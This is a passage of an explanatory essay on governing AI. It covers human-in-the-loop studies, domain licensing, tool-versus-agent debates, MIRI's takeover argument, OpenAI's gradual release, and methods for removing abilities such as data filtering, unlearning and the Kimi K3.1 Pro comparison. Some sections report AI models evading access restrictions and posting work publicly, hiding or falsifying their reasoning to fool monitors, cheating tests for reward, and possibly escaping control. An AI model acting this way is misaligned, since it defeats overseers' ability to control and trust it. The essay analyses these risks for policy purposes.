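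Most of these experiments predate current models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall loss or gain in its studies from 2022 and 2023. The same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, has since repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find and read the papers, and collected 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments test the AI by itself.

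A doctor's approval has tended to make results worse when the AI system already outperforms doctors, which weakens the case for requiring approval of every decision such a system makes. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argued that keeping people in the loop to correct errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* lists Emanuel among the essay's authors, along with a venture capitalist and the head of a health technology company.

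Clinicians' approval can also be a formality. The legal scholar Price warns that clinicians tend to trust automated recommendations and are often too rushed to check them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Toro-Tobon argues in *Clinician in the loop* (2026) that relying on clinicians' approval shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

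The experiments do not show that people are useless as a safeguard. They measured average performance, some of them on as few as 15 images, so they could hardly have revealed whether a person would catch a rare disaster. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final decision. The 2026 results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments. These studies mostly tested something closer to a doctor signing each prescription than to one who watches for unusual patterns and can switch the system off.

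### From better on average to fit to act alone

An article in the newsletter Second Thoughts argues that once a company has shown a safety record like Waymo's, "we should roll out the red carpet". A reader replied that Waymo's record is so good partly because the company expands carefully. The author agreed that companies should be cautious, but wanted governments to stop getting in their way. The reader's point still matters for a licence, because the record is evidence about the software as the company has been running it, and weaker evidence about the same software in a new city or in ten times as many cars.

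An average also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Two copies of a program can easily make the same mistake on the same morning, while two pharmacists seldom do.

The numbers in this example are invented. Pharmacists in a country check a million prescriptions a day and let through 1,000 that poison the patient. Hospitals can treat 3,000 poisonings a day. About 1% of treated patients die, compared with 20% of untreated patients. A company offers software that makes a tenth as many errors over the year, but every copy makes the same error on the same day, about once a year.

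| Who checks the prescriptions | Errors per year | Errors on the worst day | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 365,000 | 1,000 | 3,650 |
| Software, if its errors were spread evenly | 36,500 | 100 | 365 |
| Software, with all its errors on one day | 36,500 | 36,500 | 6,730 |
| Software for 5%, pharmacists for the rest | 348,575 | 2,775 | 3,486 |

Using the software everywhere cuts errors by 90% but nearly doubles deaths. On the bad day, hospitals treat 3,000 patients, of whom 30 die. The other 33,500 go untreated, and 6,700 of them die. If hospitals had room for everyone, only 365 would die, the same number as would die if the errors were spread over the year. So shared errors are worse than separate ones when they overwhelm the resources that limit the damage, such as hospital beds or repair crews.

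Errors that cluster on a single bad day also make the software look better in tests. In a 90-day trial covering 90 million prescriptions, the company would have a 78% chance of missing the bad day and reporting no errors. For this kind of fault, the trial contains 90 independent cases, one for each day, rather than 90 million. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about three years without a bad day to show that bad days come less than once a year.

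Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes a less dramatic fault of this kind in Waymo's software, which could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Regulators investigated incidents in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo issued a recall, but officials in Austin reported more incidents after an earlier software update.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence need not cover every copy at once. In the example, an authority could limit the software to 5% of prescriptions. Hospitals would then cope even on the bad day, and 164 fewer people would die each year than with pharmacists alone. Above about 5.6%, hospitals would run out of room on that day, so the authority would have to estimate the worst day to set the cap. The cap also gives up most of the benefit the software could offer if its errors were independent. *Driving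 across the uncanny valley* (Crooked Timber, 2020) describes a similar request for a limited number of vehicles, in which General Motors was asking US regulators to allow up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels or pedals.

An authority could also introduce the software in stages. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) includes a two-year provisional licence, which in the example would leave a 14% chance of missing the bad day. Sending each update to a few pharmacies first would catch faults that appear quickly, but not one triggered by a particular date or a rare drug shortage after every pharmacy has the update. A permanent cap would still limit the damage, but only if it is politically possible to impose one. An earlier draft, the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), would require a two-thirds vote of the licensing board for any rule that restricts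 what medical AI may do.

A cap for each company would not be enough if the companies shared a supplier. *Regulating Robotaxis* suggests that competition could improve safety, because independently developed driving systems could eventually back each other up. But if ten pharmacy companies, each with 5% of the market, built their products on the same foundation model, one fault could affect half the country's prescriptions. To set the cap properly, the authority would need to know which model each licensed product runs on.

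## The case that general systems cannot be kept narrow

Licensing by domain assumes that people can let a general system act in one domain and stop it from acting in any other. Some of the earliest writers on AI risk argued that this is impossible or would not last. They first considered a simpler restriction, letting a general system give advice but never act on it.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

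In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a small nonprofit that wanted to make a superintelligent agent friendly to people. He thought the plan would probably end in disaster, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He also thought the nonprofit had overlooked a safer kind of AI.

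His example was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into accepting the first. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the second of two steps:

- A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and then shows people that action, its likely results and the alternatives.
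- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

If programmers can separate the step that works out an answer from the step that acts on it, they can leave out the second. Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all existing software. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its candidate answers and their scores without speaking any of them.

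Unlike Google Maps, the system he had in mind could advise on anything. In Aguirre's terms, it would be very general and very competent, and would count as a tool only because it lacked autonomy.

Some people had told Karnofsky that such a system would need to act to gather data. He replied that it could work from a fixed set of data, perhaps with a few safe actions such as running a web search, and ask people for anything else. People could stop reviewing a step once experience showed that the system handled it well, so his proposal already contained a small version of licensing by domain.

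In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), the institute's co-founder, accepted that a system of this kind might be the best design, but argued that it was much less simple than it sounded. A route planner can calculate the length of any route it considers. A system that plans cures for diseases has too many possible plans to examine, so the shortcuts it uses to search partly determine which plan people see.

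People may also be unable to check the plan. If you ask a chess program why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of continuations. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell from reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted.

Programmers could require explanations that people understand, but the system would then choose its words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. *Tools versus agents* gives a blunter example, in which a system asked to prevent human suffering offers two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. Any reader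 would reject the first plan, but Yudkowsky was worried about plans with faults the reader can't see.

If a system selects explanations by how people will react to them, people's approval is no longer an independent check on the plan being explained. Whether real AI advisers work this way is an empirical question. Google Maps does not model its users' psychology. A chatbot comes closer to doing so if its developers train it on users' ratings, because answers that please people then score higher. This worry would be much weaker if experiments showed that people can reliably find faults in advice from systems much more capable than they are.

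### Why advisers turn into agents

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to advise rather than act because he thought most software already worked that way. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without consulting anyone. A computer moves data around its memory, a car adjusts its stability control, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Software that consults people is easier to notice because they interact with it directly. For other software, programmers have usually found that getting human advice isn't worth the trouble.

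The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued this point more fully in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The "want" in the title stands for the pressures on people who build and buy AI. Branwen argues that agents are better than tools at getting things done, and that they become more intelligent because they can act.

The first advantage has a logical core. An agent can do whatever a tool can do, because it can always stop and show someone its plan. Let *A* be the set of actions that consist only of giving advice, *B* the set of all other actions, and *V*(*a*) the value of action *a* to the owner. Then

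max *V*(*a*) over *A* ∪ *B* ≥ max *V*(*a*) over *A*

A perfect chooser never does worse by having more options. This is true whatever the options are, so no experiment could refute it, but we can infer little from it about imperfect choosers. A system that sometimes chooses badly can do much more damage with access to a bank account than without it.

The economic argument is that the advantage will usually be large enough to decide which systems people buy. Suppose a clerk takes an hour to settle an insurance claim. Software decides in one second, but a person needs five minutes to review the decision. The software alone is 3,600 times as fast as the clerk, but with a reviewer it is only about 12 times as fast. Making the software ten times faster would raise the first figure to 36,000 and barely change the second. So as AI improves, a company that keeps a person in the loop falls further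 behind a rival that doesn't.

For the same reason, Branwen regarded any agreement to use only tools as unstable. But speed matters less where mistakes are expensive, and the law can make them more expensive. Branwen's claim would be wrong for an industry in which companies did better by keeping human approval, even though they were free to remove it and had software good enough to work without it. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that adding a person made results worse when the AI alone was better than the person alone, which gives Branwen some support.

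The second advantage is that a system able to take actions can also use them to learn. Branwen's examples include choosing which data to study, deciding how long to think about a problem, looking things up in a database, adjusting its own design and running new experiments. The methods that train a system to act in the world can also train it to make these choices.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature at which a compound breaks down. It knows only that the answer lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows whether the compound survives at one temperature. A program that learns from tests at random temperatures would need about 2,000 tests. A program that picks the temperatures needs ten, because it can start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range.

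The arithmetic is certain for this problem, but real data are noisier, and many questions can't be divided so neatly. Whether choosing one's own data matters this much for intelligence in general is an empirical question. For several years the evidence seemed to go against Branwen, because the biggest improvements came from language models that learned to predict a fixed collection of text they had no part in choosing. Since then developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded when they work. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, by Axios reporter Mills (2026), names it as one of the techniques behind the rapid recent gains. Branwen's claim would look wrong again if models that learned only from fixed data caught up with models that learn by trial and error.

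Language models also showed that a tool can easily be turned into an agent. A model that only produces text becomes an agent once someone writes a short program that carries out the commands in its text and feeds the results back to it. Karnofsky was right that a very capable general system could exist without acting on its own, but its owner can usually turn it into an agent in an afternoon.

All of this counts against systems that only advise, but it is a weaker argument against narrow systems, because Branwen uses "action" broadly enough to include choosing the next temperature to test. A laboratory can let a program make that choice without letting it send email. A robotaxi is already an agent and gets every advantage that comes from acting, but it acts only on roads. Licensing by domain is also compatible with the argument, because it lets systems act in the domains where they have qualified.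 Someone arguing that these arrangements also fail would have to show that ability in one domain brings dangerous ability in others.

### Whether abilities come together

Yudkowsky makes part of that case with the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. To find such solutions, people had to work out the deep structure of the puzzle and write software to exploit it. So a general planner that improved on humanity's best solutions would need to do original computer science and write its own code, even if its owner cared only about the cube.

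The same argument is stronger for a task like curing a disease. Somebody has to decide which experiments to run, write programs to analyse the results, raise money, recruit patients and convince a regulator that the treatment works. A system that did the whole job would have to be good at planning, programming and persuasion, which are much the same abilities it would need to escape human control.

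This argument combines three claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the whole job includes all those tasks. Hardly anyone disputes this empirical claim about medicine, though AlphaFold did a valuable part of the job without persuading anyone.

It doesn't follow that a single system has to do all the tasks. Drug companies divide them among chemists, programmers and lawyers, and Drexler would similarly divide them among separate AI services. The claim that one general agent will outcompete specialised systems anyway is economic. It depends on how much time and information a company loses when it passes work between specialists, and it would be false if teams of specialised systems with human managers cured diseases as quickly and cheaply as general agents. Even the Rubik's Cube is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because the program that solved every position in 20 moves can't do anything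 else. Its creators needed general ability, but they didn't have to build it into the program.

The last claim is that training a system to excel at one hard task also makes it good at others, whether or not anyone wants this. If so, a developer who set out to build a superhuman system for medical research would also end up with one that is skilled at hacking. Mills reports that the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have advanced quickly in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research together, and that these advances have made them hard to contain in the companies' own tests. This pattern is consistent with the claim, but it doesn't show that skill in one subject produced skill in another, because the companies deliberately train their models in all of these subjects. Attempts to remove abilities from general models are a better test. If developers could remove hacking skill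 and leave medical skill intact, this part of the argument would fail.

A system's habits can also carry over between tasks, even if its skills do not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The persistence that helped it with hard problems also led it to look for ways around the limits on what it could access, which nobody had asked it to do. Earlier models had usually given up at such limits. So an owner who uses a model only for mathematics might still have to worry about what it does when it is blocked.

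### MIRI's conclusion

The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants governments to stop companies from building general AI that is smarter than people. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI with human-level generality would probably soon become superintelligent, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that current methods would very likely give it the wrong ones. MIRI expects this to lead to human extinction.

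MIRI supports the first of these steps with facts about hardware and the history of narrow systems. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting more chips. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten a professional at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself in three days to play better than any human, without seeing any human games.

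The Go results are good evidence that AI can pass human ability quickly once it gets close, but not that abilities develop together, since AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go and gained no skill at anything else. MIRI expects weaker systems to have an odd mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills, and strong ones to fall well outside the human range. If MIRI is right, AI may beat people in some domains and lag in others, but only temporarily. A policy that relied on gaps in a model's abilities would then stop working as those gaps closed.

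A licence to deploy would also come too late if a superintelligent system might escape during training or testing, so MIRI wants controls on what companies build. Its predictions about superintelligence are empirical, but the obvious way to test them would be to build the kind of system it considers dangerous. Even without that test, its case would weaken if developers could show how to give very capable systems the goals they intended, and could confirm that the method had worked by some means other than watching the systems behave well.

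In a 2023 article for *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He said he might allow one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. This AI could not be trained on internet text, and developers would have to stop training it before it began to talk or plan. He would drop the exception if it complicated the halt.

MIRI's governance researchers were more accommodating in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would prohibit training that used more than 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and would monitor training above 10^22. An international body could make exceptions for fields it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. AlphaFold would need no exception because its training took about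 2 × 10^20 operations, well below the monitoring threshold.

These limits depend on size, so they would allow some general systems. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 chatbot model that could discuss almost any subject, took a little over 8 × 10^23 operations to train and would have been legal if monitored. A driving system trained on an enormous amount of video might need an exception. In practice, MIRI's plan would permit weak general systems and many strong narrow ones, which is close to what Aguirre wants.

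### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI agrees that the future of AI is general but has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. It releases general systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and tries to learn from what happens, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

OpenAI used to think of artificial general intelligence as a single moment when AI would go from toy problems to changing the world, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. On that view, developers could only rehearse for that moment and treat every earlier system with great caution. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and says that releasing each one teaches developers about safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and lets people benefit sooner.

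This is similar to Karnofsky's complaint about plans that nobody can test along the way. OpenAI wants the feedback to come from real use. A narrow-first strategy would supply less of that feedback, because a decade of experience with protein predictors would teach very little about how a general agent behaves when millions of people give it instructions.

OpenAI cites its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of too much caution. Miles Brundage, who used to lead its policy research, disagrees. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the company released GPT-2 in stages, which was already iterative deployment, and that the caution made sense given what people knew then. If Brundage is right, a company can release a model gradually and still hold it back for months, and the disagreement is about how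 long each stage should last.

The best evidence for OpenAI's approach comes from the long-running model that looked for ways around its limits. OpenAI's tests missed the problem before staff began using the model. Because only some staff had access and the company was monitoring their use, it noticed the problem, suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the first several weeks.

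The episode also counts against relying on a licensing exam, since a fixed set of tests failed to predict how the model would behave in use. But only some of one company's staff were using the model, and the company could suspend their access. Even so, the model got past restrictions meant to cut it off from outside systems and posted some of its work on a public website, where other developers picked it up. At most, the episode supports expanding access slowly from a small, supervised group. It doesn't show that public release, which is what most people mean by deployment, is a safe way to discover a model's faults.

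Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that learning this way will cause some harm. He thinks the world should put up with some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). He makes an exception for catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). At a conference in New York on 18 November 2026, he described contact with reality as the only way his company knows to make the technology safe, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*). He also said that the race between companies was bad and that the moment called for more caution (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

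The argument is most vulnerable in its exception for catastrophes. People can learn from mistakes only if they survive them and can correct them. Each system must also resemble the one before, so that earlier lessons still apply. Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question. The first would fail if the earliest clear sign of a new danger were a disaster, and the second would fail if capabilities jumped between releases. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) describes two schools of thought about AI, and only one of them holds that society will have time to adapt, as it did to the printing press.

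In OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible while leaving humanity in control. They treat this as a reason both to keep building smarter AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They value competition because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles, that the limits on how far AI may outstrip people should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability.

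Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, thinks this amounts to having no limits. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures grows, so Downes has a point if the companies decide how confident to be. The thresholds might still constrain them if outsiders could block an increase. Either way, neither principle mentions domains, so OpenAI would restrict how intelligent a system may become but leave it general.

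### Doubts among the people who build the models

A week before that statement, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said the companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale and had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

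A company releasing a model gradually can learn from its use only if it can see what the model is doing. Reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and as models improve, they get better at passing by cheating. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch plans to misbehave, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false account to satisfy whoever is monitoring them. If a model behaves well because it detects monitoring, months of good behaviour in a small trial are weak evidence of how it will behave later.

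The report relies largely on anonymous sources and doesn't give the share of employees who hold these views. People who are worried may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, some of the sources have direct knowledge of models that outsiders can't examine, and neither company's printed response disputes their account. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* had already described slowing some of the company's most advanced training runs so that work on safeguards could catch up.

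Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a delay in training a recent model to allow for more security. Landymore reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve that model's security and alignment. The spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because a company's responsibility begins in training and covers how it uses its own models.

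That remark matters because one option under discussion resembles a narrow-first strategy. Companies would keep their strongest general models to themselves and sell outsiders products for particular kinds of work, such as science and mathematics. Outsiders could then no longer ask the full model for help with an attack. But employees would still use the general model, perhaps even to design its successor. The public would also lose the chance to find out what the model can do, which is the main benefit OpenAI claims for gradual release.

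## Whether an ability can be removed from a general model

If a developer could remove hacking from a general model without reducing its medical skill, much of Yudkowsky's argument would fail. The model could still do nearly everything else, but it couldn't break into a network for anyone. Developers have tried to remove abilities by filtering training data and by unlearning. They can also leave the ability in place and let only vetted customers use it.

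### Leaving a subject out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model stays ignorant of a subject when its training data leaves that subject out. As a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons, it used a public set of exam questions that experts had written on virology, genetics and laboratory methods. The questions come close to dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves.

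The filter had two stages. A language model compiled a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject, and any training document with fewer than two of those words passed without further review. This cleared more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small classifier then checked whether each remaining document was really about the subject. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

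O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. They left the data unfiltered for one model. For another, they removed every document that the keyword list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a short final phase. For a third, they used the classifier in the final phase to restore documents that the list had flagged by mistake, so they removed only 4.96% in that phase.

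It was hard to measure what the models didn't know, because a program that always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the original exam, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never showed the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version and showed no loss on general tests, which included 53 subjects outside biology.

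The filtered models also resisted learning the missing knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training withstood less than a tenth as much. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this resistance isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get. The harmless research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

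Filtering takes little compute, but the developer has to choose the forbidden subjects before training begins, and correcting a bad choice may mean training the model again. Filtering by keyword also removes a lot of ordinary science. O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect. Their models were small and could handle only text, so the results may not apply to the largest systems.

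O'Brien and colleagues found a more basic limit, which is that filtered models can still use information they are given. They wrote 1,000 new questions and supplied each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. They had never learned the subject, but they could understand text about it, and an agent with a search engine can find such text itself. The researchers point out that a person with the same search engine could read it too, so the model may not add much. They also suggest that a company could use this ability by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library and opening the library only to customers it trusts.

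"Deep Ignorance" also tested teaching the models falsehoods, in addition to filtering their training data. Another AI rewrote biology papers to include errors, and the results were mixed into the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the models' scores. The paper suggests that the models may have picked up enough of the style of biology to guess better.

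### Confining a subject to removable parts

Any filter depends on labels, and in a collection of hundreds of millions of documents some labels will be wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a method called Selective Gradient Masking that is less sensitive to these errors. The developer reserves some of the network's parameters for the unwanted subject. When a document is labeled as covering that subject, training on it updates only the reserved parameters. After training, the developer deletes them, which removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

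The rest of the network could still learn the unwanted knowledge from documents that should have been labeled but weren't. Very little leaked this way in a synthetic test with two languages, one of which was to be removed. A second test used Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In both tests, the method gave a better trade-off than data filtering between removing the unwanted knowledge and keeping everything else. It also resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge, though it required some extra computation.

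In principle, a developer could get both versions from a single training run, then give the complete one to vetted biologists and the reduced one to everyone else. That would be much cheaper than training two models. But the two tests involved a language and a school subject, which are both bodies of knowledge. They don't show that a developer could confine something like planning, or persistence at a hard problem, to a removable part of the network.

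### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant for general models that already exist, which their developers would rather not retrain from scratch. In a typical method, the developer trains the finished model further on two collections of text, one harmless and one unwanted. The training aims to keep the model's internal activity the same on the harmless text, and scrambles it on the unwanted text until the model can no longer use that activity.

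At first, unlearning works about as well as filtering. The unlearned models in *Deep Ignorance* scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions, where low scores were the aim. They also had trouble answering even when given the relevant text, which filtering can't achieve. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend using the two methods together, although no combination they tried withstood every attack.

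Unlearned knowledge tends to come back. The Singapore Consensus concludes that unlearning can make models safer, though it also prevents some legitimate uses, and that making the effect last has been a persistent problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that the knowledge may return even when nobody is trying to restore it. The usual explanation is that training a finished model changes how it uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. This may be tolerable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, since customers can't alter the model directly, but it is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download.

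A licensing authority that retests a model after each significant update would therefore have to include the abilities that the developer had removed.

### Reserving an ability for vetted users

The largest American companies mostly leave dangerous abilities in their models and control who can use them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how this works for computer security. The models sold to the general public have safeguards that block most security work. Professionals who pass a check can apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer blocks.

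OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a similar arrangement in biology, in which vetted developers and US government partners get access to a model called GPT-Rosalind. The reasoning is that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. For example, a model does nearly the same work for someone who wants to repair a flaw in a hospital's software as for someone who wants to exploit it. Filtering would take the ability away from both people, while vetting at least tries to tell them apart.

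The restrictions burden some people who pose no threat. Anthropic says it is still working to reduce how often its safeguards block ordinary programmers trying to write secure code. Small organisations may also find it harder than large ones to prove who they are.

Someone then has to decide who counts as trustworthy. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that in June 2026 OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the Trump administration had approved. Two weeks earlier, the US Commerce Department had effectively banned Anthropic's strongest security model, and the government now restored access for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

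Vetting customers also does nothing about what the model might do by itself. It addresses the risk that criminals will ask for help with an attack. But the customer's identity hardly affects the risk that a model will use its hacking skill to get around its own restrictions, because the model still has that skill while it is doing somebody's accounts.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

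In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general model with open weights. Anyone can download and run it, so vetting users is useless. Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and published a score for a version trained with that material included. Few developers give outsiders that comparison.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test. The model receives the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and the finished program. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, including one for the previous model, Kimi K3. The last column below is calculated from these scores.

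| Model | Tasks solved | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% | 9.5 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 4.3 |

Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 points. The model would have gained 57 points over Kimi K3 with the material, and it still gained almost 48 without it, about five-sixths of the improvement. Percentages understate differences near the top of a scale, and the last column is more favorable to Moonshot because the removal more than halved the number of successes per failure. But that number was still more than eight times as high as Kimi K3's.

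Moonshot traced its model's growing hacking ability to security content in one stage of training and security exercises in another. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Its own comparison suggests that the two sources account for less than half of the growth.

General skill probably explains much of the rest. The Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, and reports gains in all of them. A model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, guessing why it fails and trying again after a mistake has most of the skills the test requires. The test also supplies the code and a hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues supplied the page containing the answer, so the model needs little knowledge of past attacks.

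Small gains in reliability at each step can also make a long attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about 35% of its attempts. If practice on ordinary programming, with no training in hacking, raises its per-step rate to 98%, it will succeed in about 82%. These figures are invented, but they happen to be close to the real scores for Kimi K3 and the released K3.1 Pro.

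Another possible explanation is that K3.1 Pro learned plenty about security before the filtering began and only later became skilled enough to apply it. Moonshot removed the material only from later stages of training, and K3.1 Pro started out as Kimi K3, which had already been trained on most of its text. If this explanation is right, filtering from the very beginning might take away much more than 9.5 points. Testing it would require training a large model with no security material at any stage, then giving it the same practice in general programming. Until then, the Kimi result shows only that late removal does little.

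Moonshot did achieve its stated goal of not advancing what freely available models can do. It reports that an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The version of K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material would have beaten that score, but the released version does not. The benefit is modest, because people who want to carry out attacks can still download a model that solves four in five of these tasks.

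### How closely abilities rise together

If general skill fills gaps like this one, models that do well in one domain should usually do well in others. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto examined this in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), using the scores of about 100 public language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The single weighted average of scores that best separated the models accounted for roughly 80% of the variation. So a model's scores on some of the tests predict its scores on the rest fairly well.

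That pattern is strong, but like the simultaneous gains inside Anthropic and OpenAI, it may exist only because developers train their larger models on more data of every kind.

Kimi K3 is an exception. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which measured its ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Its programming ability was much closer to its successor's. On Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs, Kimi reports 55.95% for Kimi K3 and 61.2% for K3.1 Pro.

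So a model can be good at programming and poor at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one possible reason. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's model Fable, and The Decoder thinks the weak hacking results fit the accusation. They would fit if Fable's safeguards had kept it from answering questions about hacking, because its answers would then have contained a lot of programming and very little about attacks. Moonshot would have filtered its training data by accident. This is only a hypothesis about an accusation, but it describes how a model could learn to program well without learning to hack well.

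About three months later, K3.1 Pro had closed most of the gap on Moonshot's test, and the cyberattack material accounted for only a small part of that improvement. MIRI expects gaps in a model's abilities to be temporary, and this one was. A regulator who had approved Kimi K3 for some purpose because it was bad at hacking would have needed to review that approval by the autumn.

### Bad conduct that spreads

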